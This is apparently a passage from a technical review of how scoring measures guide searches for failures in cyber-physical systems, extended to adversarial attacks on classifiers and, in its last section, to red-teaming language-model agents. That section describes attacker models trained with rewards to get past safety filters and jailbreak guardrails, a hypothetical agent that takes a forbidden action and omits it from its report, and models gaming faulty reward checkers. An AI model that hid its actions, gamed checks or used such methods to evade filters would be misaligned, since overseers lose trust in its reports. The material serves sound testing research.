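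Chen and colleagues' own implementation has a further problem. It derives "always" from "not eventually not", which Haghighi and colleagues rule out, so "always" also adds up margins over time. With one reading per second, a car that is 20 below its limit for 29 readings and 10 above it for one would score about +570 despite breaking the limit. This could explain why the scores stayed positive throughout their searches with this measure.

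Smoothing then adds its own error. Haghighi and colleagues replace the positive part of a margin x with the soft maximum of x and 0, which is (1/k) ln(1 + e^(k·x)). This is above zero even when x is negative and the true positive part is 0. With the sharpness k set to 10, a margin of −0.05 gets a positive part of 0.047 instead of 0, and a negative part of −0.097 instead of −0.05. For a single condition these errors cancel, so the parts still add up to exactly −0.05. They may not cancel when the measure combines the positive parts of several conditions separately from the negative parts.

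The smooth measure is unsound, as Chen and colleagues say, because the soft maximum comes out too high. They instead blame the soft minimum, writing that it tends to be too high, so that the soft minimum of x and 0 can be positive when x is negative. But that soft minimum is −(1/k) ln(e^(−k·x) + 1), which is always negative because the sum inside the logarithm is always greater than 1. The mistake may come from Haghighi and colleagues, who give the soft minimum's error as between 0 and ln(n)/k, when it is between −ln(n)/k and 0.

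### The same choice in attacks on classifiers

Researchers who attack image classifiers had similar problems some years ago. Their task is a form of falsification. The network must correctly label every image close to a given one, and the researchers search for a nearby image that it mislabels, called an adversarial example. Most attacks follow gradients because the network is differentiable.

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objective functions for making a network output a chosen wrong label. Two of them subtract the chosen label's value from the highest value among the other labels, and count a negative result as zero. One uses logits and the other uses probabilities. Softmax doesn't change the order of the labels,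 so the two functions always agree on whether the attack has succeeded.

On images of handwritten digits, with one of three methods for keeping pixel values valid, the logit version always succeeded for randomly chosen labels, while the probability version succeeded 44 per cent of the time. For the hardest labels, the success rates were 100 and 18 per cent. Cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, is minus the logarithm of the chosen label's probability. It also always succeeded, but for random labels it needed changes about 25 per cent larger than the logit version did.

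Carlini and Wagner explain the difference by following a straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The chosen label's logit rises almost steadily along the line, but its probability stays nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply. The attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the objective. For the attack to make progress on the flat part, the constant has to be about a million times larger than it should be later. Once the slope increases, the objective outweighs the size of the change and the attack takes needlessly large steps.

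Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, studied attacks that accept any wrong label. Such attacks often try to raise the cross-entropy of the correct label y, which in terms of the logits z is

ln( e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ) ) − z_y.

The first term is a soft maximum with sharpness 1. It includes the correct label's logit, so when that logit is much larger than the others, the two terms almost cancel and the slope is nearly zero. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes none of the network's decisions but has the same effect as making the soft maximum ten times sharper. The computer may then round the slopes to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow and makes the network look robust.

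Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published network. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) also rescaled the logits and found another defence weaker than it had appeared.

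The logit difference avoids the cancellation but still depends on scale. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by a second difference. With the sign reversed so that the attack lowers the score, their loss is

(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

Logits of 10, 4 and 0, with the first belonging to the correct label, give a score of 6/10, or 0.6. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the score unchanged. But the score can fall without any progress toward a misclassification. If the third logit drops from 0 to −2, the score falls to 0.5, although the correct label still leads by 6.

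They compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel. The table gives the average percentage of test images that the networks still labelled correctly under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Auto-PGD, their version of the standard attack, adjusts its step size automatically.

| Loss | Standard attack | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
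| Logit difference | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| Scale-free ratio | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by about four to six points, more than the improved step size did. The two logit-based losses had similar averages, but on individual networks the logit difference was up to 21 per cent worse than the ratio and never more than 5 per cent better. When the attacks limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the choice of loss made little difference.

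*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) examines how such losses can diverge from the error rate they stand in for when an attack covers many inputs at once. The sign of the logit loss separates correct labels from errors, but its magnitude has no limit as correct answers become more confident. An attack can therefore improve the average loss over many images just by making some correct answers less confident, without causing any new errors.

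Earlier work found that networks with a "tropical" layer, which is built from maxima, resist Carlini and Wagner's attack better than ordinary networks do. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) attributes this partly to gradient descent, which starts from whichever term of a maximum is currently the largest, and proposes a version of the attack adapted to such layers.

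## Choosing a measure for a given system and search method

Nobody can yet predict which measure will lead a search to a failure soonest. Ramezani writes that analysis can't settle the question in general, because the answer depends on the system and the requirement. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the measure and keep the system, inputs and optimiser fixed.

### Three measures with simulated annealing

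In 2019 Eddeland and colleagues compared min/max, additive and pass/fail scores, using simulated annealing as the optimiser. This method makes a random change to the current input and keeps it if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that worsens the score, which helps it escape dead ends. Each combination of measure and requirement got 20 searches of up to 1,000 simulations each. The table shows how many of the 20 searches found a failure.

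| Requirement | Min/max | Additive | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed reaches 2,000 rpm within 40 s | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| In fourth gear with the throttle between 45 and 50, engine speed stays below 3,500 rpm | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Car is in the listed gear during each of five time windows | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| After each shift, the gear stays the same for about 1 s | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Fuel mixture stays within 17 per cent of its target | 9 | 7 | 2 |

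The additive score did best in the first two rows, where a failure requires many conditions to hold together. To break the first requirement, the engine has to stay below 2,000 rpm for the full 40 seconds. The min/max score depends only on the highest engine speed. The additive score adds up the excess over 2,000 rpm at every moment, so it also falls when the engine spends less time above that speed. Breaking the second requirement takes fourth gear, a narrow range of throttle and a high engine speed at the same moment. The min/max score reflects only the condition furthest from being met.

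Graded measures lose their advantage over pass/fail when failures are easy to find. With the engine limit lowered to 3,000 rpm, every search found a violation of the second requirement under all three measures. Pass/fail was the quickest, averaging 10 simulations, compared with 17 for min/max and 20 for additive.

A single brief departure from the target mixture is enough to break the fuel requirement, and min/max did slightly better than the additive score on this requirement. The difference is clearer with a limit of 16 per cent, where min/max needed an average of 313 simulations and the additive score 589. Pass/fail needed 564, counting unsuccessful attempts as 1,000. The additive score probably did worse because it also counts the long stretches when the mixture is close to its target, which can outweigh one near miss.

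The paper lists a requirement combining vehicle speed and engine speed among those where min/max "clearly" performs better, but its results for that requirement are mixed. On the harder version, the additive score succeeded 12 times and min/max 9 times. On the easier version, both always succeeded, with the additive score taking 183 simulations on average and min/max taking 154.

Some results for the analogue-to-digital converter, the system on which Eddeland and colleagues say extra detail diluted the useful signal, appear to be misprinted. For input ranges of ±0.35, ±0.40 and ±0.45, the printed successes are 12, 19 and 20 for min/max, 20, 20 and 12 for additive, and 20, 17 and 4 for pass/fail. The additive and pass/fail figures each appear to be in reverse order. The widest range contains the narrowest and is only 29 per cent larger, so a search without guidance shouldn't drop from 20 successes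 to 4. Reversing both sets gives 12, 12 and 4 successes for the three measures at ±0.35, close to the 13, 12 and 5 reported at that range for the easiest part of the requirement alone.

On that reading, min/max and additive scores succeeded about equally often. Within ±0.45, min/max needed 144 simulations on average, pass/fail 206 and additive 297. This supports the proposed explanation that following the easiest part alone was quicker than following all three.

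### A system whose score slopes away from the failure

Eddeland and colleagues also built a system to show that a graded score can be worse than none. It has two constant inputs, u₁ and u₂, each between 0 and 1, and its output must never be negative. The output is

- −2(u₁ + u₂) − 5, if both inputs are at or above a threshold;
- 2( (u₁ + 1)² + (u₂ + 1)² ), otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.9, the output rises from 4 when both inputs are 0 to 9 when both are 0.5 and about 14.3 when both are 0.89, then drops to −8.6 when both are 0.9. An optimiser that lowers the score therefore moves towards zero inputs, away from the failures.

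| Threshold | Share of inputs that fail | Min/max | Additive | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9 per cent | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.8 | 4 per cent | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.9 | 1 per cent | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The output doesn't change during a run, so the additive score is the min/max score divided by the length of the run. Both rank the inputs in the same order. Any other measure that treats a larger margin as safer would also produce this order, so smoothing, rescaling or averaging can't solve the problem.

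A pass/fail score avoids the misleading slope, but simulated annealing with that score still needed more simulations than random sampling would. Drawing inputs uniformly at random from the whole range would take 11, 25 and 100 simulations on average for the three thresholds, while the pass/fail searches took 118, 136 and 373. Annealing probably lost time by starting each step from the current input. Eddeland and colleagues also tried scores with the correct sign but a random size, which performed worse than all three measures on every example.

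Trying extreme values would find a failure immediately here, because setting both inputs to 1 breaks the requirement at every threshold. Ramezani notes that extreme values often break specifications, and built a search method that favours them. Two inputs have only four combinations of extremes, while the ten numbers that describe the car's throttle and brake have 1,024, which is still within the competition's budget of 1,500 simulations.

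The system is artificial, but Ramezani's cruise-control simulations also had a region where following one measure led away from failures. A tester can't identify such a region from the requirement alone.

### Changing the optimiser as well

A measure that works with one solver may not work with another. In a 2020 study, Lidén Eddeland and colleagues therefore tested four solvers with each of three measures. Ramezani describes what appears to be the same comparison and names the solvers as Nelder-Mead, simulated annealing, CMA-ES and SNOBFIT. SNOBFIT, which divides the search space into boxes and fits simple models to the scores in each region, performed best overall. Ramezani calls the differences between solvers significant.

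Chen and colleagues repeated part of that study with Nelder-Mead and saw similar trends for min/max, additive and pass/fail scores. Their additive measure adds scores across the conditions of an "and" or "or", but takes an ordinary minimum or maximum over time. The 2019 version also combines scores across moments, so it could reward a car for spending less time above 2,000 rpm. A result for "additive semantics" therefore applies only to the version tested.

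### Eleven measures with Nelder-Mead

The widest comparison, by Chen and colleagues, tested eleven measures on five main problems. The first uses the transmission car with a speed limit of 100 mph, and the second uses the fuel controller. The other three are a projectile that must miss a small area, a vehicle that drives straight and turns once near an obstacle, and a vehicle that follows eleven speed and steering commands past an obstacle. Each search could use up to 500 simulations, or 1,000 for the last problem.

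Chen and colleagues made the first two problems harder. They turned off the phase in which the solver tries extreme values, because those values trivially violated the requirements, and they capped the car's throttle at 70 per cent. The table gives the number of simulations needed to find the first failure.

| Measure | Car | Fuel | Projectile | One turn | Eleven commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
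| Min/max; min/max with smooth margins | 65 | 43 | 26 | 55 | 352 |
| Additive; Sum-Min | 65 | 43 | 26 | 55 | 365 |
| TeLEx-style | 205 | 43 | 348 | 358 | 352 |
| Sum-Product; Max-Product | 397 | 63 | 359 | 53 | 560 |
| Smooth-1 | 397 | 63 | 359 | 173 | 560 |
| Pass/fail | 205 | 63 | 127 | 178 | 560 |
| Minimum-only; smooth cumulative | none | none | none | none | none |

The product-based measures needed exactly as many simulations as pass/fail on the fuel and eleven-command problems, which fits the numerical overflow that Chen and colleagues saw with products. On the car and the projectile, they did much worse than pass/fail, so a poor graded score can be worse than having no graded score.

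A tester who looked at the scores would notice the trouble with the minimum-only and smooth cumulative measures after a few simulations.

Each entry in the table is a single count, with no estimate of how much it would vary between repeats, so the table isn't enough evidence that 352 is better than 365. The identical counts in the top rows show that those measures led the search in the same way.

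Each competition requirement for the transmission car had ten attempts of up to 300 simulations. The table gives the average number of simulations in successful attempts, and the number of successes if fewer than ten attempts succeeded.

| Requirement | Min/max | Additive | Sum-Min | Sum-Product | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s (AT1) | 151.4 (8) | 156.2 (5) | 173.6 (9) | none | none |
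| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s (AT2) | 11 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 16.8 |
| First gear, once selected, lasts 2.5 s (AT51) | 34.1 | 36.4 | 9.7 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| Same for second gear (AT52) | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14 | 16.9 | 16.8 |
| Same for third gear (AT53) | 16.1 | 16.3 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Same for fourth gear (AT54) | 84.9 | 69.5 | 49.1 | 84.7 | 55 |
| If engine below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed below 35 for 4 s (AT6a) | 56 | 20.8 | 55.2 | 134.9 (8) | 87.7 (9) |
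| Same, speed below 50 for 8 s (AT6b) | 49.7 (9) | 45.2 | 55.5 | 50.6 (7) | 39.9 |
| Same, speed below 65 for 20 s (AT6c) | 29.9 | 33.8 | 25.3 | 53.3 | 57 |

Every column contains at least one best result. Sum-Min, which Chen and colleagues introduced, ranks first on four of the nine requirements and has the most successes overall.

Many of the differences are too small to mean much. When a search succeeds by luck, the standard deviation of the number of simulations it needs is about equal to the mean, so a mean over ten attempts is uncertain by roughly a third. The difference between 8.1 and 34.1 on the first-gear requirement is therefore probably real, but the difference between 11 and 16.8 on the engine limit isn't reliable. The AT1 result is much more reliable, because eight successes against none is very unlikely to be chance.

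The speed margin guides the search towards rare failures on AT1. On AT51, the gear condition has only a few possible scores, so a search using min/max can waste simulations on differences that don't bring the car closer to a short-lived first gear.

Nelder-Mead doesn't use gradients, so it can't take advantage of a measure's smoothness. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest testing the smooth measures with a gradient-based solver. They advise testers to try several measures.

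### Several scores from one simulation

Trying several measures needn't require more simulations, since a program can score the same run with each of them. It is harder to decide what the optimiser should do when the scores disagree. For example, a point that Nelder-Mead would replace under min/max may be a good one under the additive score.

In *Multiple Objective Functions for Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Ramezani, Lidén Eddeland and colleagues extended Nelder-Mead to use several measures in the same search. Ramezani presents the method as one of the thesis's contributions to more efficient falsification. They tested it on the transmission car, the converter and the two-input system with the misleading slope, with 20 runs per problem. These systems are a good test of combining measures, because different measures had done best on them in 2019. But adding more graded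 scores doesn't help on the two-input system, because they all lead the search in the same wrong direction.

A tester can also combine the formal score with a handwritten one. As Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, the tool ATheNA takes a weighted average of the two. For the 120 speed limit, the formal score has a weight of 0.4 and the handwritten score has a weight of 0.6. The handwritten score rewards a high throttle in the first 17 seconds and a low brake in the first 25. For the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements, the formal score has a weight of zero, so the search uses only the handwritten score.

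Expert knowledge didn't guarantee that a measure would guide the search well. In the 2026 results of Khandait and colleagues, ATheNA never found an input that broke the speed limit in ten attempts, although its handwritten score favours the right inputs. With the competition's fixed input format, it needed an average of 86 simulations to violate the first-gear requirement and 119 for fourth gear, compared with 21 and 48 for random sampling. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, so the optimiser may be partly responsible.

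The rank method of Sato and colleagues also gives the search more than one score, by treating the parts of a requirement as separate constraints. A loss in one score then stays visible, whereas averaging would let a large gain in another cancel it.

### Giving a language model more than a score

LLM-Falsifier, the language-model tool that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps the min/max score but adds information that an ordinary optimiser couldn't use. The tool includes the ten most recent inputs and their results in its prompt, without sorting them by score or discarding the worse ones.

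To find out which information helps, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested four prompts, each adding to the one before:

- MP1 numbers the inputs without naming them and gives only the min/max score of each run.
- MP2 adds the requirement and the names of the signals, such as "throttle" and "speed".
- MP3 adds values of the output signals at several times during each run.
- MP4 adds the critical time, which is the moment that set the score, and the signal values at that moment.

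A program finds the critical time by following the min/max rules down through the formula. At an "and" it follows the part with the lower score, and at an "always" it goes to the moment with the lowest score. When time operators are nested, the critical time can differ from the worst starting moment. In one example, a signal x must be at least 0 at some point between 1 and 3 seconds after every moment in the first 10 seconds. The worst starting moment is 2 seconds, so the score is the highest value of x between 3 and 5 seconds. That value occurs at 3 seconds, which is the critical time, and slightly lowering the signal there reduces the score from 0.6 to 0.54.

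This works only because a single moment determines the score under min/max semantics. Under a time average, every moment contributes, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that the idea would need rethinking for other measures. Masking hides information from a numerical optimiser, but here it makes it easy to show the language model which moment determined the score.

The prompt comparison used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with little reasoning. Each entry gives the number of successes in ten attempts, each limited to 100 simulations, followed by the average number of simulations in the successful attempts.

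| Requirement | MP1 | MP2 | MP3 | MP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (AT1) | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| Speed limit of 50 while the engine stays slow (AT6b) | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| First gear lasts 2.5 s (AT51) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spacing in a line of five cars (CC5) | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |

For the simple speed limit, the names were enough. AT6b is harder because the car has to speed up early without revving its engine too high. Most of the improvement there came from the output values in MP3. The critical time brought a smaller gain, which may be partly due to chance. On the five-car requirement, the prompt with the least information did best, so a plausible explanation of the inputs can also mislead the model.

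The names may help in two ways that this experiment can't separate. The model could use them to reason that more throttle means more speed, as an open-source model did in the reasoning Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues print. The names could also prompt it to reproduce solutions from its training data, because these benchmarks have been public for years.

The main comparison used MP4 and gpt-5-mini with high reasoning effort, and ranked the results against the tools in the 2025 competition by success rate, with ties broken by the average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. On six of the 14, it found a failure in the first simulation of every attempt.

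It found nothing on four requirements: AT51, AT54, one for a steam condenser, and one for a magnet controlled by a neural network. The magnet requirement was a version that tolerates larger errors, which makes it harder to break. The 100-simulation cap is part of the reason for these failures, since the other tools could run up to 1,500. But FReaK, the strongest tool of 2025, broke all four in fewer than 50 simulations on average. FReaK learns a linear approximation of the system and uses a solver to pick the input with the lowest predicted score.

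Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute LLM-Falsifier's failures on the first- and fourth-gear requirements to flat scores, because the min/max score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5. The second- and third-gear requirements have the same flat scores, but LLM-Falsifier broke both in every attempt. Random sampling also broke the second- and third-gear requirements, after 4 and 19 simulations on average, but it succeeded in only one of ten attempts for first gear and three of ten for fourth. A flat score therefore matters most when violations are rare.

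On the ordinary version of the magnet requirement, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one of ten attempts. Random sampling succeeded every time, after an average of 39 simulations. At that rate, random sampling would succeed within 100 simulations in about 93 per cent of attempts, so the 100-simulation cap can't explain LLM-Falsifier's poor result. The language model's assumptions about the system apparently led the search away from inputs that random sampling would have found.

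Stronger models did better on some hard requirements. On the requirement that all five cars stay apart, gpt-5-mini succeeded in all ten attempts, gpt-5-nano in one and an open-source model in none. But gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds to make each proposal for the car, so the method makes most sense when simulations are slow to run.

### The 2026 competition

Eight tools entered the 2026 competition, and Khandait and colleagues declare no winner. FReaK didn't take part. The two new tools, GLLMPro and CRLFal, both change the information the search gets from a run.

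GLLMPro gives a language model the requirement, the signal names and the past scores, but not the output signals. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses the input piece by piece. After each piece, a monitor estimates how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation. The agent receives that estimate as its reward, so it can learn which part of a run helped.

The table compares them with random sampling and with ForeSee, which scores some parts of a formula as numbers and the rest as true or false. All the figures are for inputs that jump between constant levels at set times.

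| Requirement | Random | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | none | 472.6 (8) | 30.7 | 1 |
| AT51 | 20.5 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 36.4 |
| AT54 | 47.9 | 40.4 | 23.3 | 161 |
| AT6b | 472.2 | 252.4 | 53.3 | 316.7 (9) |

CRLFal succeeded in every attempt on all ten transmission requirements, within a budget of 100 simulations. Its results on AT1 and AT6b suggest that feedback during a run is valuable when failures are rare. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, though, because CRLFal also uses a different optimiser from the other tools.

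GLLMPro was much less efficient on AT6b than on the plain speed limit. AT6b was also the requirement where output signals helped most in the LLM-Falsifier experiment. This hints that GLLMPro would benefit from seeing the signals, but the evidence is weak because the two tools used different input formats and models.

Random sampling found violations of nine of the ten transmission requirements in every attempt. It beat most of the tools on AT51, so that requirement is a poor test of guidance in this input format. In the other format, where teams choose how to build the signals, random sampling violated AT51 in only one of ten attempts.

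### A procedure for choosing

The results don't support a fixed ranking of measures, but they do support an order of work.

1. Decide which inputs are realistic before comparing measures. The format of the inputs changed random sampling's success on AT51 from one attempt in ten to ten in ten, a larger effect than most changes of measure.

2. Simulate extreme values and a batch of random inputs, and save every run. If this finds failures quickly, a pass/fail score may be enough. If 100 random runs find none, failures probably make up less than about 3 per cent of the inputs, and guidance is worth some effort.

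3. Score the saved runs with several measures. Drop any measure that gives nearly every run the same value, stays at zero or produces numbers too large for the computer. This would have ruled out the minimum-only score and warned against the products. If the flat scores come from gears or other discrete signals, look for a related quantity that varies smoothly, or use feedback from within the run.

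4. Start with the form of the requirement. When one bad moment or one broken condition is enough, as with a speed limit, begin with min/max on a common scale. If one part is much easier to break than the others, search on that part separately, since extra detail slowed the search on the converter. When many conditions must fail together, or one condition must fail for a long time, try an additive score that also adds over time. That combination produced the 19 successes against none in the 2019 experiment.

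5. Fit the measure to the optimiser. Smoothing a measure for Nelder-Mead is wasted effort, but a gradient-based solver needs the smooth version. For a language model, keep min/max and add the signal names, the output values and the critical time, but run the bare prompt as well, because the added information made the five-car search worse.

6. Compare the remaining measures with pass/fail, using the same optimiser and at least 20 attempts each if simulations are cheap. Count an unsuccessful attempt as the full budget. On one engine requirement in the 2019 study, min/max averaged 60 simulations when it succeeded and the additive score 172, which makes min/max look faster. But min/max failed in 4 of 20 attempts, and with those included the averages are 248 and 172.

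7. If simulations are too expensive for such a comparison, divide the budget among two or three measures and keep a share for random inputs. Testing the measures on an easier version of the requirement is risky. With the engine limit at 3,000 rpm, pass/fail was the fastest of the three measures, and at 3,500 rpm it found nothing.

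## Scoring runs when red teaming language-model agents

Red teaming is the search for inputs that make an AI system behave in ways it should not. A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine or an email program. Red teaming an agent can follow the same loop as falsification, but the run is a record of text and tool calls instead of speeds and distances. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each step as the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run.

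A program can check some requirements on such a record directly, for example that the agent never called a payment tool. Whether a report misled the user depends on what the text means, so testers usually leave that question to a judge, a model that reads the run and scores it. *AdversaBench* (2026) points out that a lenient judge misses real failures and a strict one reports too many.

Soundness is therefore no longer guaranteed. In a sound semantics the score can't contradict the verdict, because a program computes both from the same signals. A judge can give a high score to a run that broke no rule, and the search will then look for more runs like it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows a similar failure when a language model trains on rewards from a faulty checker. In one set-up, after 320 sampled responses, the share of test answers that the checker accepted had risen from 69.5 to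 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent.

The same input can also produce different runs, so one run gives only a rough score. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) look for instructions that lead one simulated agent to obtain private information from another. In each round they try 30 candidate instructions once each, then run the best one ten more times. The repeats matter because the best of the 30 may have scored highest by chance. If every instruction caused a leak in 10 per cent of runs, there would be a 96 per cent chance of at least one leak in the 30 single runs.

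Judges usually give higher scores to worse behaviour, so the searches described here try to raise the score instead of lowering it.

### A forbidden action missing from the report

In a hypothetical failure, an agent takes a forbidden action during a run and leaves it out of its report to the user. A judge scores the action and the omission separately from 0 to 1, and the run counts as a failure only if both scores reach 0.5.

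| Run | Action | Omission | Failure | Minimum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The mean gives run A the same score as run B, although the agent in run A reported what it did. A search that raises the mean could therefore settle on flagrant actions that the agent reports honestly.

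The minimum ranks run B first but ties runs A and C, because it uses only their omission scores, which are equal and lower than their action scores. If the judge is reliable, this does little harm, since both runs meet the first condition and fall equally short of the second. But a judge is more likely to be wrong about a borderline 0.6 than about a 0.9, so run A is the safer starting point. The minimum would also give 0.1 to a run with scores of 0.2 and 0.1, which meets neither condition.

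Under additive semantics too, when only one part of an "or" holds, the score is that part's margin, however badly the other part fails. The requirement is "no forbidden action, or no omission". The first part fails by 0.4 in run A and by 0.1 in run C. The second part holds by 0.4 in both, so both runs score 0.4.

The product ranks the three runs in a sensible order, but no threshold on it separates failures from other runs. A run with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 isn't a failure, yet its product is 0.36, higher than run B's 0.25. A tester could use the product to guide the search and check the two scores separately to decide whether a run failed.

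### Tests of how to combine a judge's scores

The clearest controlled test of such compensation is in medical advice, not red teaming. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained small language models on rewards from a judge that checks each answer against a list of criteria. When the reward was the usual weighted sum of the criteria met, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria it trained on, but lowered it from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria that training didn't use. The trained model wrote four times as much, and in one answer the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

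The experimenters then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the reward combined them, grouping the criteria so that a group counted only if every criterion in it held. This recovered a third of the loss, whereas cutting the answers' length by 42 per cent recovered almost none. A fuller version, which also rewrote each group as one description and added a condition that cancels it, reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, better than the sum but well below the untrained model.

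The weakness of the sum was visible before any training. The experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how each reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the sum and lowered it by 0.3 under the grouped criteria. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by less than one point under either. A red teamer could run the same check on a judge by editing saved runs in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict and seeing whether the score changes.

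Requiring every criterion in a group to hold prevents a high score on one from making up for failure on another, but early in a search the reward may be almost as flat as a pass/fail score. If the criteria are independent, improving one raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that all the others hold. With two others that each hold 10 per cent of the time, the improvement raises the expected reward by only 1 per cent as much as it would if both always held.

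In *RedTopic* (2025), Ding, Zheng and colleagues tested several ways of combining scores while training a model to write test prompts that produce harmful replies on many topics. When they left the scores separate, the scores for variety outweighed those for harmfulness and readable language. They then tried the harmonic mean, which for two scores a and b is 2ab / (a + b), twice the harmonic sum in additive semantics. It gives runs A, B and C scores of 0.18, 0.5 and 0.17, so it stays close to the minimum but still separates A from C.

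Taking the harmonic mean of all six scores pushed training towards whichever were easiest to raise. Ding and colleagues chose to use the mean mainly for scores that conflict, such as harmfulness and variety of topics, and found it less useful for scores that tend to rise together. They penalise low variety in wording only when it falls below a threshold.

A reward can also use one score as a gate. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) multiplies a test prompt's other scores by a score for how faithful it is to the chosen objective. A fluent prompt that has drifted to an easier objective therefore receives almost no reward.

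### Graded and staged rewards

Many red-teaming systems train an attacker model to write the tests instead of searching over inputs one at a time. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tests the safeguards around a bank's language models. Each round has four goals, and the attacker makes 12 attempts at each. A scorer gives every reply a compliance score c from 0 to 1, and the attacker's reward is 1 − c. A reply counts as a break only if c is below 0.25.

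The attacker learns from how each attempt compares with the other attempts at the same goal. For an attempt with reward r, the comparison is

advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.1).

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all twelve rewards in a group are zero, each equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. Liu and colleagues drop any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001.

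A pass/fail reward would often produce such groups. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed, about 89 per cent of groups of 12 contain no success. A graded reward can still separate a reply that partly engages with the request from a flat refusal. The table shows the formula's results for a few invented groups. Its last column leaves out the 0.1, as does the standard formula in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025).

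| Rewards in the group | Advantage of the highest | Advantage of the 0.1s | Highest, without the 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 0.3 and eleven 0.1s | 1.2 | −0.1 | 3.3 |
| One 0.9 and eleven 0.1s | 2.3 | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| One 0.9, one 0.3 and ten 0.1s | 2.2 | −0.3 | 3.2 |

In the first group, the attempt with a reward of 0.3 gets an advantage of about 1.2, so the attacker moves towards partial engagement. This is useful if partial engagement leads to a break, but otherwise the attacker can keep collecting rewards of 0.3 without approaching 0.75.

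The added 0.1 makes the size of the difference matter. Without it, one attempt that scores higher than eleven equal ones gets 3.3 whether its reward is 0.9, 0.3 or 0.11, so a tiny fluctuation in the judge's score could steer the attacker as strongly as a real break.

A run wrongly scored 0.9 does more damage than a missed success. Its advantage is about 2.3, almost twice that of the run scored 0.3 in the first group. If both runs are in the same group, as in the last row, the advantage of the 0.3 run falls from 1.2 to about 0.4, and the attacker learns mainly from the judge's mistake.

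Some systems have a filter that can block a request before the language model sees it. If a blocked request and a refusal from the model earned the same reward, the reward wouldn't show whether the attacker had passed the filter. Liu and colleagues therefore give blocked requests zero, while requests that reach the model can earn an intermediate reward. This encourages the attacker to get past the filter first, much as a large constant on the trigger does in additive semantics. They also give zero to empty replies and unreadable judge outputs, and leave those attempts out of training so that a broken connection doesn't count as a success or a failure.

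### Comparisons of pass/fail and graded rewards

Few experiments have changed only how the reward is graded. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three rewards in a red-teaming test. Attackers trained with a pass/fail reward succeeded in 82 per cent of cases, those trained with a judge's score from 0 to 10 in 88 per cent, and those trained with the paper's own reward in 96 per cent. Failures were common in this test, since even choosing actions at random succeeded 64 per cent of the time. The results are therefore little evidence about rare failures, where grading helped most in physical systems.

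Two comparisons outside red teaming found little difference. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a tool-using model to answer questions and changed only the final reward, from exact match to partial credit for overlapping words. The average result was 48.0 per cent with exact match and 48.2 per cent with partial credit. When about half the answers are right, a pass/fail reward already varies a good deal, so partial credit adds less.

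In *R3S* (2026), a method for training models to reason in several languages, a three-level reward gave slightly worse results than a pass/fail reward (46.8 against 47.4 per cent). The paper attributes this to the small number of checks behind each reward. A finer scale needs a more accurate estimate, and noise can move an answer from one level to the next.

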